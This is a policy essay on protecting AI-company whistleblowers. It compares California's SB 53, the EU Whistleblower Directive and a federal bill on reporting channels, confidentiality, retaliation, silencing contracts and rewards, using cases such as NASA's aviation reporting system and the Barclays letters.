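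The word "reasonable" also leaves the company a lot of freedom over who runs the channel. The company could choose its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or an executive whom employees might want to report. Ganz and Koch recommend making the channel independent of both, putting the board in charge of it, and letting people report to the board directly.

SB 53 also leaves a gap in its protection for internal reports. When a danger breaks no law, FindLaw's text of the section protects an internal report only if it goes to someone with authority over the employee or to another covered employee who can investigate. Company lawyers who run the anonymous channel may be neither. An employee could therefore use the channel the law requires the company to provide, be identified, and find that her report was not protected. A court would probably try to avoid this result, but legislators could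 rule it out by adding the channel to the list of protected recipients.

The Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels. Each company must have an impartial person handle reports, give feedback within three months and explain clearly how to report to the authorities instead. It must open the channel to its workers and may also open it to contractors, shareholders and former staff.

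### Should the employer hear first?

California, the EU and the federal bill all let insiders go straight to an authority. Under the EU Directive, member states are to encourage internal reporting first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. In California, an employee can report a violation to any government or law enforcement agency. But a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if she goes to the Attorney General or "a federal authority", and LawAI doubts that this phrase covers members of Congress.

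The main arguments for requiring employees to report internally first are accuracy and speed. If an engineer can't find the results of a required safety test, a manager may know where they are, and if the company did skip the test, it can run it long before a lawsuit would end. Internal reporting also keeps trade secrets inside the company and saves time for the government office that receives reports, which may have only one AI expert.

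An internal report can expose the person who makes it. If an engineer searches a test database on Monday and the company receives an anonymous complaint about missing results on Tuesday, it may be able to identify her from its access logs.

Telling the employer first also warns the company before officials have asked for any records. The engineer may not know beforehand how her manager will respond. An honest manager would run the test, but a dishonest one might run it late and pretend that it took place before the release, or agree with colleagues on an explanation.

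Requiring employees to report internally first would also create legal disputes. Courts would have to decide whether a chat message to a manager counted as an internal report, and how long an employee had to wait for an answer. An employee who got either point wrong could lose her protection even though her report was true. Former employees and outside evaluators might have no internal channel.

Requiring whistleblowers to tell their employer first also seems mostly unnecessary, since about half of those in the study of False Claims Act lawsuits had already done so. A requirement would mainly affect the other half, some of whom probably had good reasons not to.

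Insiders should therefore be allowed to choose whether to go to their employer or the authority first, and be helped to choose well. An employee who finds a weak password should normally start with the security team, but one who learns that managers have hidden a skipped test should be able to go to the authority first. The authority can still ask whether she has told her employer and, if not, why not. Her answer would help officials judge whether contacting the company would put her or the evidence at risk.

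## How can a reporter's identity be protected?

An employer can often guess who made a report without seeing it. If officials start asking about a test that only a few people knew had been skipped, the company can narrow its suspicions to those people.

Suppose that 40 people at the engineer's company could open the evaluation file that should contain the results of the biological-weapons test. Eight of them attended a meeting about it, and three of those eight objected in writing to releasing the model. If the engineer reports only that the file has no results, she is one of 40 people who could have written the report. Repeating what a manager said at the meeting narrows that to eight, and mentioning the written objection narrows it to three, even if she sends the report encrypted.

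A company can also combine clues. Its access log might show that 12 of the 40 people opened the file in the week before officials called. If only one of the three objectors is among those 12, the company will probably conclude, rightly or wrongly, that she is the reporter. The other two objectors are also at risk, because a manager who cannot tell which of the three reported him may punish the wrong one.

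Officials would still like to know about the objection, since it shows that managers had been warned. The engineer can safely tell them about it if they protect it as they would her name and never mention it to the company. If officials later demand all the company's messages about the test, those should include the objection, and officials can then rely on the company's own copy.

### Traces on devices and in documents

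A company that manages its employees' laptops can record which websites they visit and which files they copy or print. Ordinary web encryption stops other people on the network from reading what the engineer types, but they can usually still see which site she contacted. Some employers also decrypt and inspect traffic on company machines. Her personal phone is safer, unless it is connected to the office wifi.

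Documents can also reveal who reported them. A text file may contain its author's name and editing history, and a photograph may record where and when it was taken. Many colour printers add tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. A company can also give each person a slightly different copy of a sensitive document, so that a leaked copy shows whose it was.

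The FBI's 2017 affidavit against Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, shows how such traces narrow the list of suspects. A news outlet had shown the government a copy of a classified report. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed it, and government records showed that six people had. Of the six, only Winner had emailed the outlet from her work computer, apparently to ask for a podcast transcript. She had leaked to journalists, but an employer could use the same method to find someone who had reported to an authority.

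The wording of a report can also identify its author, for example if she uses British spelling in a mostly American team. An AI developer has years of staff messages to compare with the report, and very good tools for doing so. A reporter could ask a chatbot to rewrite her report in a blander style, but not a chatbot that her employer runs. It is safer if officials never show the company her text and put any questions in their own words.

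### How a secure inbox works

Two well-known open-source systems let people send documents without giving a name or an email address. The Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains SecureDrop, which is mainly for newsrooms. GlobaLeaks is more common in public bodies, including Italy's anti-corruption authority. A channel for AI insiders could work in much the same way:

1. The engineer uses her own device, away from the office, and opens the inbox in Tor Browser. Tor sends her connection through several relays, none of which knows both who she is and which site she is visiting. Her internet provider can still see that she is using Tor, which would be conspicuous on an office network where nobody else does.
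2. She writes her report and attaches any documents. The system encrypts them so that only the designated officials can open them. SecureDrop's instructions tell staff to decrypt files on a computer that never connects to the internet.
3. The system gives her a random case code, which is a string of words in SecureDrop and a 16-digit number in GlobaLeaks. There is no email address for resetting it, so if she loses the code she loses access to the case.
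4. Officials leave questions in the inbox, such as which folder should have contained the results. She returns with her code and answers them.
5. Before sharing a document with colleagues, officials remove its metadata, the hidden information about its author and history. They keep the original under tighter control, because the metadata may help to prove that the document is genuine.
6. If she chooses to give her name, officials store it separately from the report and link the two with a case number. An expert who checks the technical claims has no need to see it.
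7. The system records every time an official opens the report, but doesn't record the engineer's network address. If the report leaks, investigators can see which officials had read it.

These measures protect the engineer from hackers, curious officials and her employer's network logs. They do much less to stop her employer from guessing that she made the report, because few people knew about the missing test. Officials therefore also have to be careful about what they repeat.

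### What is known about the AI Office's tool

On its page about the tool, the European Commission mentions "documented internal procedures" for protecting whistleblowers' identities, but does not describe them there. Pingen reports that the office has committed to certified encryption and to limiting which staff can see reports.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a charity, gives more detail in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). Three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The office also chose to follow the confidentiality standards that the Whistleblower Directive sets for national authorities, which AIWI calls unprecedented for an EU-level body. AIWI is not a wholly independent judge, because it gave some advice on the channel's policies, but it admits that it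 cannot verify the protections in practice.

A private supplier appears to host the tool. The address that Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives for it belongs to Integrity Line, a commercial product of the German company EQS Group. The European Banking Authority (2023) uses the same company for its own whistleblowing channel, according to its public record of how it handles personal data. A specialist supplier may run a server better than a small government office can. But an insider has good reason to ask whether the supplier can read reports, whether it records visitors' network addresses and whether the inbox works over Tor, since the Commission's page does not cover these points. She should also read the tool's FAQ and confidentiality policy before she sends anything.

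### Legal duties to keep a name secret

Technical measures can't stop an official from telling the company who reported it. The confidentiality rule in Article 16 of the Whistleblower Directive, which applies to both internal and external reporting, is meant to prevent this. The rule covers clues to a reporter's identity as well as her name, so it should protect the engineer's mention of the written objection, which would narrow the possible authors to three.

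The chapter also limits the records that an authority keeps, which reduces what can leak. The authority may record a phone call only with the caller's consent, and must offer her the chance to check and correct the transcript. It must delete personal data that are plainly irrelevant to the report, and may not store the report for longer than necessary.

In the United States, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme forbids the agency from disclosing information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. The main exception is information the SEC must give a defendant in a public case. The SEC may also share information with certain other authorities, such as the Justice Department, but they must keep it confidential. A whistleblower who reports through a lawyer can remain anonymous even to the SEC and still qualify for a reward, though she must give her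 name before the SEC pays her. An AI insider can use these rules only if she is reporting a possible breach of securities law.

California's protection is weaker. The hotline statute, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires the Attorney General to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential, but only "during the initial review" of the call. It does not define when that review ends, so an insider could lose this protection just as officials begin to take her report seriously. Still, LawAI understates the protection when it writes that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirements.

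SB 53's exemption from public records requests partly fills the gap, but it applies only to reports from covered employees. Other employees would have to rely on the general exemption for complaints to the Attorney General. Both exemptions let officials refuse to hand over a report, but neither forbids them to mention it to the company.

In SB 53, the California Legislature protected developers' secrets more carefully than the identities of insiders who report. When a company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of AI, the office must restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". The law has no such rule for insiders' reports. The Attorney General may pass those reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. She must first consider a list of risks, but the risk to the employee is not on it. Legislators could solve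 most of these problems by adopting the rule in Article 16, which would apply for as long as the state held the report.

### Courts, company lawyers and state secrets

No authority can guarantee that a reporter's name will stay secret. A California state commission warns in its guidance, *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, that its staff do not have "final control" over whether to disclose an informant's identity, because the commission itself or a court could decide that disclosure was in the public interest. An authority that runs an AI reporting channel should give a similar warning before it asks for a name, since a court cannot order it to disclose a name it never learned.

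Courts sometimes need to know who the reporter is because the accused is entitled to a defence. Article 16 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) allows disclosure for this purpose when the law requires it and it is necessary and proportionate. Under the directive's definitions, the accused can be a company, so an AI developer could rely on this exception. The authority must tell the reporter before it discloses her identity and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would jeopardise the investigation or the court case. A warning may give her time to find a lawyer.

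How much the company needs to know about the engineer who reported it depends on the evidence. If the Attorney General's case is that the company has no record of the biological-weapons test, the company can answer by producing the record, and it makes little difference who noticed the gap. If the case depends on what a manager told the engineer in private, the company will want to question her, and a court would probably let it. Officials can therefore protect her best by treating her report as a lead and proving the breach with evidence they collect themselves.

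Trade secrets create a similar problem. Article 16 forbids authorities to use or disclose them beyond what proper follow-up requires. This should make a company less worried about what its staff hand over, but it may still want to find out who took a document. The engineer can reduce the risk of being identified by giving officials the document's name and location instead of taking it, so that they can demand it from the company. This works only if the authority has the power to demand documents and does so before anyone deletes them.

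A public web inbox is the wrong place for classified information, however good its encryption. Some developers work for the military, and their employees may commit a crime if they send classified material to an official who is not authorised to receive it. In the United States, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can receive some of these reports through special procedures. SB 53 offers less help because it doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. The inbox should carry a warning not to upload classified material and instructions for reaching an official with the right clearance, since insiders might otherwise reveal classified information while asking where to send it.

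### What NASA removes before it shares a report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, is the best-known large-scale example of keeping reporters' names secret. NASA says the system has collected more than 1.4 million reports since 1976 and has never exposed a reporter's identity. Pilots were sceptical at first, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

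On the paper form, the reporter writes her name and phone number on a strip at the top, so that NASA can call her if anything is unclear. NASA then tears off the strip, stamps it with the time and returns it to her as a receipt, according to FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. The form, reproduced by NASA (2021), states that "no record will be kept of your identity".

Protecting a reporter's identity requires removing more than her name, because other details could identify her. According to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, expert analysts also remove everything else that could directly or indirectly reveal who she is. Staff can then retrieve the report only by a number that nobody can trace back to her. In its sister system for railways, NASA sometimes makes a detail more general instead of deleting it, so an exact departure time might become "early morning".

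An AI authority could not copy all of NASA's system. If a pilot misreads a confusing runway sign, NASA can publish the lesson without naming the airline. But the Attorney General cannot enforce SB 53 against an unnamed developer, and a company that learns officials are asking about its biological-weapons test will know which team to suspect. NASA's system also excludes accidents and crimes. Under the FAA's older circular, NASA referred reports of these to the authorities without removing the reporter's identity, so the reports most likely to lead to a prosecution did not get the strongest protection.

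Most reports in NASA's aviation reporting system are not secret from the employer. NASA expected about 126,000 reports in 2025, about 107,000 of them from airlines forwarding their own staff's safety reports. The airline has these reports before NASA does, so NASA's secrecy mainly protects the reporter from the FAA and the public.

NASA's methods would be more useful for sharing information between public bodies. If California's Attorney General wanted a safety institute's opinion on test results, staff could first remove everything that might identify the source. The stamped receipt is also worth copying, because if the company later fired the engineer, she could use it to prove that she had already reported the missing test.

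### The Barclays letters

In June 2016 a board member at Barclays, a British bank, received an anonymous letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to represent a shareholder and raised concerns about a newly hired employee. The letter also criticised how the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, had handled those concerns at a previous employer. Three days later the bank received a similar letter, apparently from its own staff.

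The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, describes what Staley did next. He did not try to identify the second letter's authors, because he recognised that the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect them. But he thought the first letter came from a malicious outsider, and told the bank's security department to find its author. Colleagues advised him to stop, and he did. In July he heard that the claims about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and ordered the search to resume.

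The FCA pointed out that a search for the author of one letter could have led to the authors of the other. The engineer's colleagues would face the same danger if her company tried to identify her.

In May 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley a total of £642,430, about 14 per cent of his annual income, after a discount for settling early. According to the FCA, the regulators also required Barclays to report to them every year, until the end of 2020, any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

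The Staley case shows that regulators can punish an executive personally for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. They punished him for failing to act with the due skill and care that banking conduct rules require, and did not find that he lacked integrity. No equivalent rules apply to AI executives in California.

Legislators should amend SB 53 to forbid developers from searching for the author of a report. They should be wary of copying the exception in Barclays' policy, which allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower if its investigators found the allegations false and malicious. An accused manager will often believe the allegations are false and malicious. It would be safer to require the authority's permission for any search, so that nobody at the company could make that decision alone.

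### When an anonymous report is hard to test

*National Confidential Reporting Schemes*, an article on aviation reporting, says that the main drawback of anonymous reports is that nobody can call the reporter back. California's guidance warns that an investigation may stall if the first message contains too little information. A two-way inbox helps only if the reporter returns to read her messages, and she may not, especially if weeks pass without a question.

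Officials also need to know whether an anonymous reporter is really an insider, since she could be a competitor or somebody who asked a chatbot to invent a convincing story. Officials can test her by asking for details that outsiders are unlikely to know, such as the internal name of the evaluation or the date of the meeting. But if she gives the date, they can infer that she was probably one of the eight people there. Because the questions that best establish her credibility also reveal the most about her identity, officials should ask only as many as they need.

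Anonymity is more of an obstacle when an engineer reports that her team stopped testing too early than when she reports a missing test. Officials can confirm that a test is missing from the company's own records, and would need to ask her few questions. To assess a claim that testing stopped too early, they would have to judge whether she understands the subject, which might take several long conversations. If the case reached court, an anonymous message would be poor evidence of what a reasonable team should have done.

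An authority should accept anonymous reports and let the reporter decide later whether to give her name. Officials could tell her when they cannot proceed without her name, who would learn it, and whether she might have to testify. She could also ask a lawyer to confirm to the authority that she works for the company and had access to the relevant file, without revealing who she is. If her employer retaliates, she will usually have to identify herself to get help, and she can then use the case code from her report to show that she made it.

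## How should the law deal with retaliation, silencing contracts and lost income?

An insider's identity can leak even through a confidential channel, and some insiders decide to give their names. Anyone thinking of reporting will therefore want to know what her employer could do to her and whether the law would do much about it.

### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what happened to earlier whistleblowers and why they came forward. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and nearly three-quarters took place in the United States. Each case typically took 90 minutes to three hours of reading,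 mostly of interviews and news reports. Where the sources left a question open, the study gives a range. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a "no", and the higher figure counts it as a "yes".

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Between 27 and 37 per cent faced harassment, and employers unjustly fired between 20 and 30 per cent. Four people received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half the sample, though it helped a few.

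At least 43 per cent had to overcome a fear of retaliation before they reported. About as many doubted that anyone would act on what they said, or risked losing social standing. A law against retaliation can help with the fear, but it does little about the doubt or the loss of social standing.

Money was a motive in eight of the 30 cases, while at least 26 people had some moral motive and at least ten bore a grudge. We can't infer from these figures how many people would respond to a reward, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them one.

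The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who reported and succeeded, so it cannot show what stopped everyone else. It also includes only famous cases. Brutal dismissals may have helped make them famous, so the true rate of retaliation may be lower than the sample suggests. With a sample of only 30, chance alone could move the retaliation figure by about 17 percentage points in either direction, even if the lists were representative.

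The bias towards famous cases matters less, though, for understanding how an engineer decides whether to report. She has probably never seen a representative sample of whistleblowers either, but she has heard of the famous ones, most of whom suffered for reporting.

### How an anti-retaliation rule works

Suppose the engineer tells California's Attorney General on 1 March that nobody ran the biological-weapons test. On 10 April the company fires her, and her manager says she had been missing deadlines.

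She must first show that she did something the law protects. Her report to the Attorney General qualifies if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. California's general whistleblower statute, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation, for example by declining to sign a safety report that she knows is false. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not mention refusals, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add protection for them.

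The whistleblower must also show that the company harmed her. Dismissal is the obvious example, but most laws cover many other harms. The EU Whistleblower Directive covers transfers, withheld promotions and damage to her reputation, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to how it applies to AI.

The hardest part is usually proving that the report led to the harm, because a sensible manager won't write down that he fired someone for calling the Attorney General. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. An outsider cannot know who is right, and a court might find it difficult too.

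The burden of proof therefore decides many cases. Under California's SB 53, the engineer has to show that her report was probably a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, though not necessarily the main reason. She might show that her manager knew of the report, that he had praised her work in February, and that colleagues who missed the same deadlines kept their jobs. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons, which is a much higher standard than the balance of probabilities.

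The general statute has a similar rule. California's courts disagreed about whether to apply it or a tougher test borrowed from discrimination cases until the state's Supreme Court settled the question in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in 2022 (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025; Smith, 2026).

Confidentiality makes it harder to prove that a company punished an employee for reporting. If the Attorney General has kept the engineer's name secret, the company can say it did not know who made the report, and she may have to show that her manager had guessed. California's general statute helps because it forbids an employer to retaliate against someone it "believes" has reported or may report. It would also protect a colleague whom the manager mistook for the reporter and fired, and an employee whom he fired before she could report. SB 53's section forbids retaliation only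 "for disclosing" information, and the federal bill forbids it only "because of any lawful act" that the person did. Both should adopt the general statute's wording.

Timing can also count as evidence. Gitau and colleagues would have the law presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of her report, unless the employer proves otherwise. The engineer lost her job after 40 days, so the presumption would cover her. They cite a California law that took effect in 2024 as the model. California does have such a presumption, described in the Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, but it is in neither SB 53's whistleblower section nor the general whistleblower statute. An employee would have to rely on another part of the Labor Code, and it would be simpler to write the presumption into SB 53.

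Employers might object that a failing employee could make a report just to protect her job, and some people will probably try this. But she would still need a reasonable belief that something was wrong, and a company with an honest reason for firing her will normally have a record of it from before she reported.

### The laws compared

Once the engineer has a case, she needs a place to bring it, enough time to file and an adequate remedy. The table compares the rules on these points in California, the EU and the federal bill. The California column gives SB 53's rules for "covered employees", broadly safety staff, and the general statute's rules where SB 53 has none.

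| | California | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee shows | Her report contributed to the harm | She reported and then suffered harm | Her report contributed to the harm |
| What the employer must then prove | It would have acted anyway | The harm was unrelated to the report | It would have acted anyway |
| Where she goes | State court or the Labor Commissioner | National courts or authorities | Labor Department, then federal court |
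| Deadline | None in SB 53; one year for a complaint to the Labor Commissioner under the general statute | Varies by country | Up to ten years for a lawsuit, but see below |
| Main remedies | Damages and legal fees | Reinstatement and full back pay, with further damages in some countries | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| Help before the case ends | Court order on reasonable cause | Interim relief under national law | No court order expressly provided |
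| Fine for retaliation | Up to $10,000, paid to the employee | Varies by country | None |

The EU Whistleblower Directive has the best rule on proof because an employee doesn't have to produce evidence about her manager's motives, which he knows far better than she does. Its remedies are weaker because each member state writes its own version.

SB 53's best feature is that a safety employee can ask a judge for an order against the company as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that it has retaliated. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct might frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A court could tell the company to keep employing her while the case continues, although the company might have to put her on paid leave if nobody on her team will speak to her. The company can still discipline her for something unrelated.

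SB 53 specifies less about what a whistleblower receives if she wins. Luskin complains that it has no proper set of remedies and no limitation period. This is a fair criticism of the section by itself, but SB 53 also preserves every other remedy under state law. Someone who reports a violation can use the general whistleblower statute, which makes the employer liable for damages. Safety staff who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law are worse off, because the general statute does not protect such reports.

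The $10,000 penalty is too small to be a deterrent. LawAI contrasts it with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the least that counts as large, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The employee's own lawsuit is a better deterrent, if she can afford to bring it. Since 2021, California courts have been able to make a losing employer pay her legal fees, which Smith thinks made many good claims worth pursuing for the first time.

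Under the federal bill, the engineer first files a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. This is a sensible compromise, since a complaint is cheaper than a lawsuit but may take a long time.

A whistleblower could lose her claim sooner than the bill's deadlines suggest. The bill forbids a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, "or" more than three years after she learned the important facts, and in any case after ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as giving her whichever of the two shorter periods ends later, but a court could also read it as barring her once either has passed. Before suing, she must also complain to the Department of Labor under a procedure borrowed from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows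 only 90 days. An engineer who spent four months recovering and looking for a lawyer might already have lost her claim. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer period for the first complaint into the bill.

The bill also contains no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues suggest up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, which is enough for managers to notice. They also propose prison sentences for individuals who retaliate on purpose, of up to one year normally and up to five if the victim had reported a substantial danger to the public. The longer sentence seems excessive, because most AI safety reports concern a danger, so the five-year maximum would apply in most cases. A moderate fine on the manager personally might deter retaliation just as well, and would be easier to impose.

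### Europe since 2 August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. One sentence in the AI Act provides that the Directive "shall apply" to such reports (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Enforcement of the Act began on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

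Insiders who used the AI Office's tool before then had no automatic protection and, as AIWI warned them, had to rely on the office's promise of confidentiality. The position of someone who reported in June and lost her job in September is less clear, because Article 87 doesn't specify whether protection depends on the date of the report or the date of the dismissal. A court may have to decide.

Protection also depends on national law, because a directive works mainly through the laws member states pass to carry it out. According to Koivula and Koch, every member state had passed one by July 2025. But the Commission had not yet confirmed that all these laws met the Directive's standards, and its 2024 report had found that several fell short, including on retaliation. Koivula and Koch also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. An employee in such a country could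 argue that Article 87 protects her anyway, but she would be safer asking a local lawyer before she reports.

The Directive offers little protection to most staff of American developers. Koivula and Koch say that it protects people whose professional relationship falls under EU law, wherever they live, so it does not cover an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract.

### Contracts that silence

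If a company frightens its staff into silence, no one reports a breach and there is nobody to retaliate against. Companies usually do this with non-disclosure agreements, which forbid people to share confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company even using public facts. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements imposed both restrictions.

Some secrecy is reasonable. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain its rival's model weights by hiring one employee who had access to them. But American law generally lets adults sign away their rights, and companies tend to write secrecy agreements broadly to be safe. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against a genuine whistleblower, but an engineer deciding whether to report can't count on that.

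An agreement can keep people silent even if no court would enforce it. In a March 2026 report cited by Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping agreements deter people who don't know that they are unenforceable. Few engineers have read the relevant cases, and a letter from the company's lawyers can be frightening even when it is wrong.

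Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, a company may not impede anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. A restrictive agreement can break the rule even if it has not silenced anyone. The SEC can bring the case itself, so the employee does not have to reveal her identity or pay a lawyer. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. They also say that companies keep writing such agreements, so the rule has not solved the problem, but it does give a company's lawyers a reason to delete a restrictive clause before an employee sees it.

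AI staff can already make limited use of the SEC rule. Luskin reports in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required them to get the company's approval before telling federal officials anything, and to give up any reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements. But the SEC rule concerns securities violations, so a contract could comply with it and forbid a report about a missing safety test.

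SB 53 comes fairly close to the SEC's approach. A frontier developer may not even "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. For everyone else, the general statute forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports of lawbreaking, but does not mention contracts. A judge would probably treat a standard agreement that every new employee signs as a policy. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding "contract" to that list.

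The larger weakness is enforcement, because the $1 million penalty does not cover silencing contracts. It applies only to listed violations, such as breaking a safety framework or hiding an incident. An employee could sue over the contract herself, but if it has scared her into silence, she will probably be too frightened to sue. The Attorney General should be able to seek the full penalty for such a contract even if no employee has complained.

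Under the federal bill, no contract can waive the rights it gives employees. The engineer could therefore report and then defeat the company's claim that she had broken her agreement. The bill does not stop the company from asking her to sign, or from reminding her of what she signed. Gitau and colleagues would add a ban, modelled on the SEC's rule, on any agreement that someone could reasonably understand to restrict protected reports. The Directive, like the federal bill, makes waivers ineffective, but it also requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders a report.

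Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would free an employee to criticise her company in a newspaper. A lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI would be void where it prevented a report to the Attorney General, but it might still bind her in an interview. A confidential channel does not require voiding the promise completely, but there is a good case for doing so, because criticism based on public facts reveals no secrets and the company's main excuse for the restriction does not apply.

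The easiest improvement would be to make the exception for reporting easy to see. A law could require every secrecy agreement at a frontier developer to state plainly on its first page that nothing in it prevents employees from reporting to the named authority, and that they don't need anyone's permission to do so.

### Equity, arbitration and visas

A frontier developer can put more pressure on its staff than most employers can, because so much of the staff's wealth may be in company shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity.

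Suppose half of the engineer's pay is equity and she is out of work for a year after the company fires her. She loses about $280,000 in salary and about the same amount in shares that would have vested. Under the federal bill, she would be entitled to double back pay. If a court counts only her salary, she gets about $557,000, which only replaces what she lost. If it also counts the shares, she gets about $1.1 million. Gitau and colleagues call the case law thin and contested, and cite a California decision, Shah v. Skillz, which held that stock options are not wages. She could also claim the shares as ordinary damages, but courts often consider their value speculative, especially when the company is private and its shares have no daily price.

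Vested shares are safer in law, but not always in practice. Staff of a private company can often sell their shares only in a tender offer, where the company lets them sell to investors it has approved. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the company can use its control over these sales to make people sign restrictive agreements. They want Congress to add a sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as a form of retaliation. That sentence should also mention exclusion from share sales, since a company could otherwise leave a former employee with $2 million in shares that she cannot sell.

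Another common term sends any dispute between the employee and the company to private arbitration, where an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. Hearings are usually closed to the public, so other employees may never learn that the company retaliated. The federal bill would let the engineer go to the Labor Department and then to court even if her contract required arbitration. The Directive also makes such agreements ineffective. SB 53 does not mention arbitration, and California could not easily fill that gap by itself, because federal arbitration law overrides many state restrictions. This is one of the better reasons for having a federal statute as well as state ones.

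Employees on work visas risk even more. Many AI researchers in the United States hold an H-1B or a similar visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship. If the company fires them, they may lose their right to live in the country and years of progress towards permanent residence. Double back pay three years later would do little to compensate someone who had to take her children out of school and leave.

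The federal bill does not mention immigration. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing a visa petition in response to a report should count as retaliation. A person who credibly showed that such retaliation had put her immigration status at risk could stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. She would get this permission when she filed the complaint, without having to win it first. Because some people might file weak complaints to stay longer, the proposal would require documents showing the report and what the employer did next. Beri and Baker suggest the S visa, which the United States gives to some foreign informants and witnesses. It could help someone abroad who knows about smuggled chips, but it is less suited to an engineer who already lives and works in California.

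A quick court order keeping the engineer on the company's payroll would solve several of these problems, because her shares would keep vesting and her visa would remain valid. SB 53 already allows such orders for safety staff. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding them to the federal bill, which may be the most cost-effective of their proposals.

### Should the state pay for reports?

All of these remedies try to put the engineer back where she was before she reported, whereas a reward would leave her better off. Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty their information produces, similar to the 10 to 30 per cent that the SEC pays, and perhaps more. They rely on economic work by Givati, who found that the best reward rises with what the company gains from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting it. Both may be very large in AI. Beri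 and Baker add that the reward must be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise an employee and her company could agree to break the law, pay the fine and split the profit.

None of the AI laws in force offers such a reward. The federal bill doesn't either, as Luskin notes.

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is small when the penalty is small. If the Attorney General wins the maximum penalty of $1 million for the missing biological-weapons test, a reward of 10 to 30 per cent comes to between $100,000 and $300,000. For an engineer on $557,000 a year, that is about two to six months' pay. The penalty depends on how severe the violation was, so a court might set it at $200,000, which would bring her between $20,000 and $60,000. If the company settles without a penalty, or the Attorney General never sues, she gets nothing. These rewards are too small to justify risking a career,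 although they might pay for a good lawyer.

Copying the SEC's programme exactly would be even worse, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and a single violation of SB 53 could never bring a penalty that large. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to the California Legislature. The same percentages of that maximum would have produced awards of between $1 million and $3 million.

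In Europe, a percentage award could instead be too large. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover could reach €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and 30 per cent of that would be €90 million for one report. A sensible scheme would combine the percentage with a minimum and a maximum sum. The minimum could be, for example, two years of the reporter's total pay, which the state could collect from the company on top of the fine.

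In reply to the usual objection that money attracts weak reports, Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to fines. Obeying the law stops being worthwhile if officials fine honest companies because of false reports, but those companies have nothing to fear when officials discard them. They note that the SEC rewarded only 47 people in a year when it received nearly 25,000 tips.

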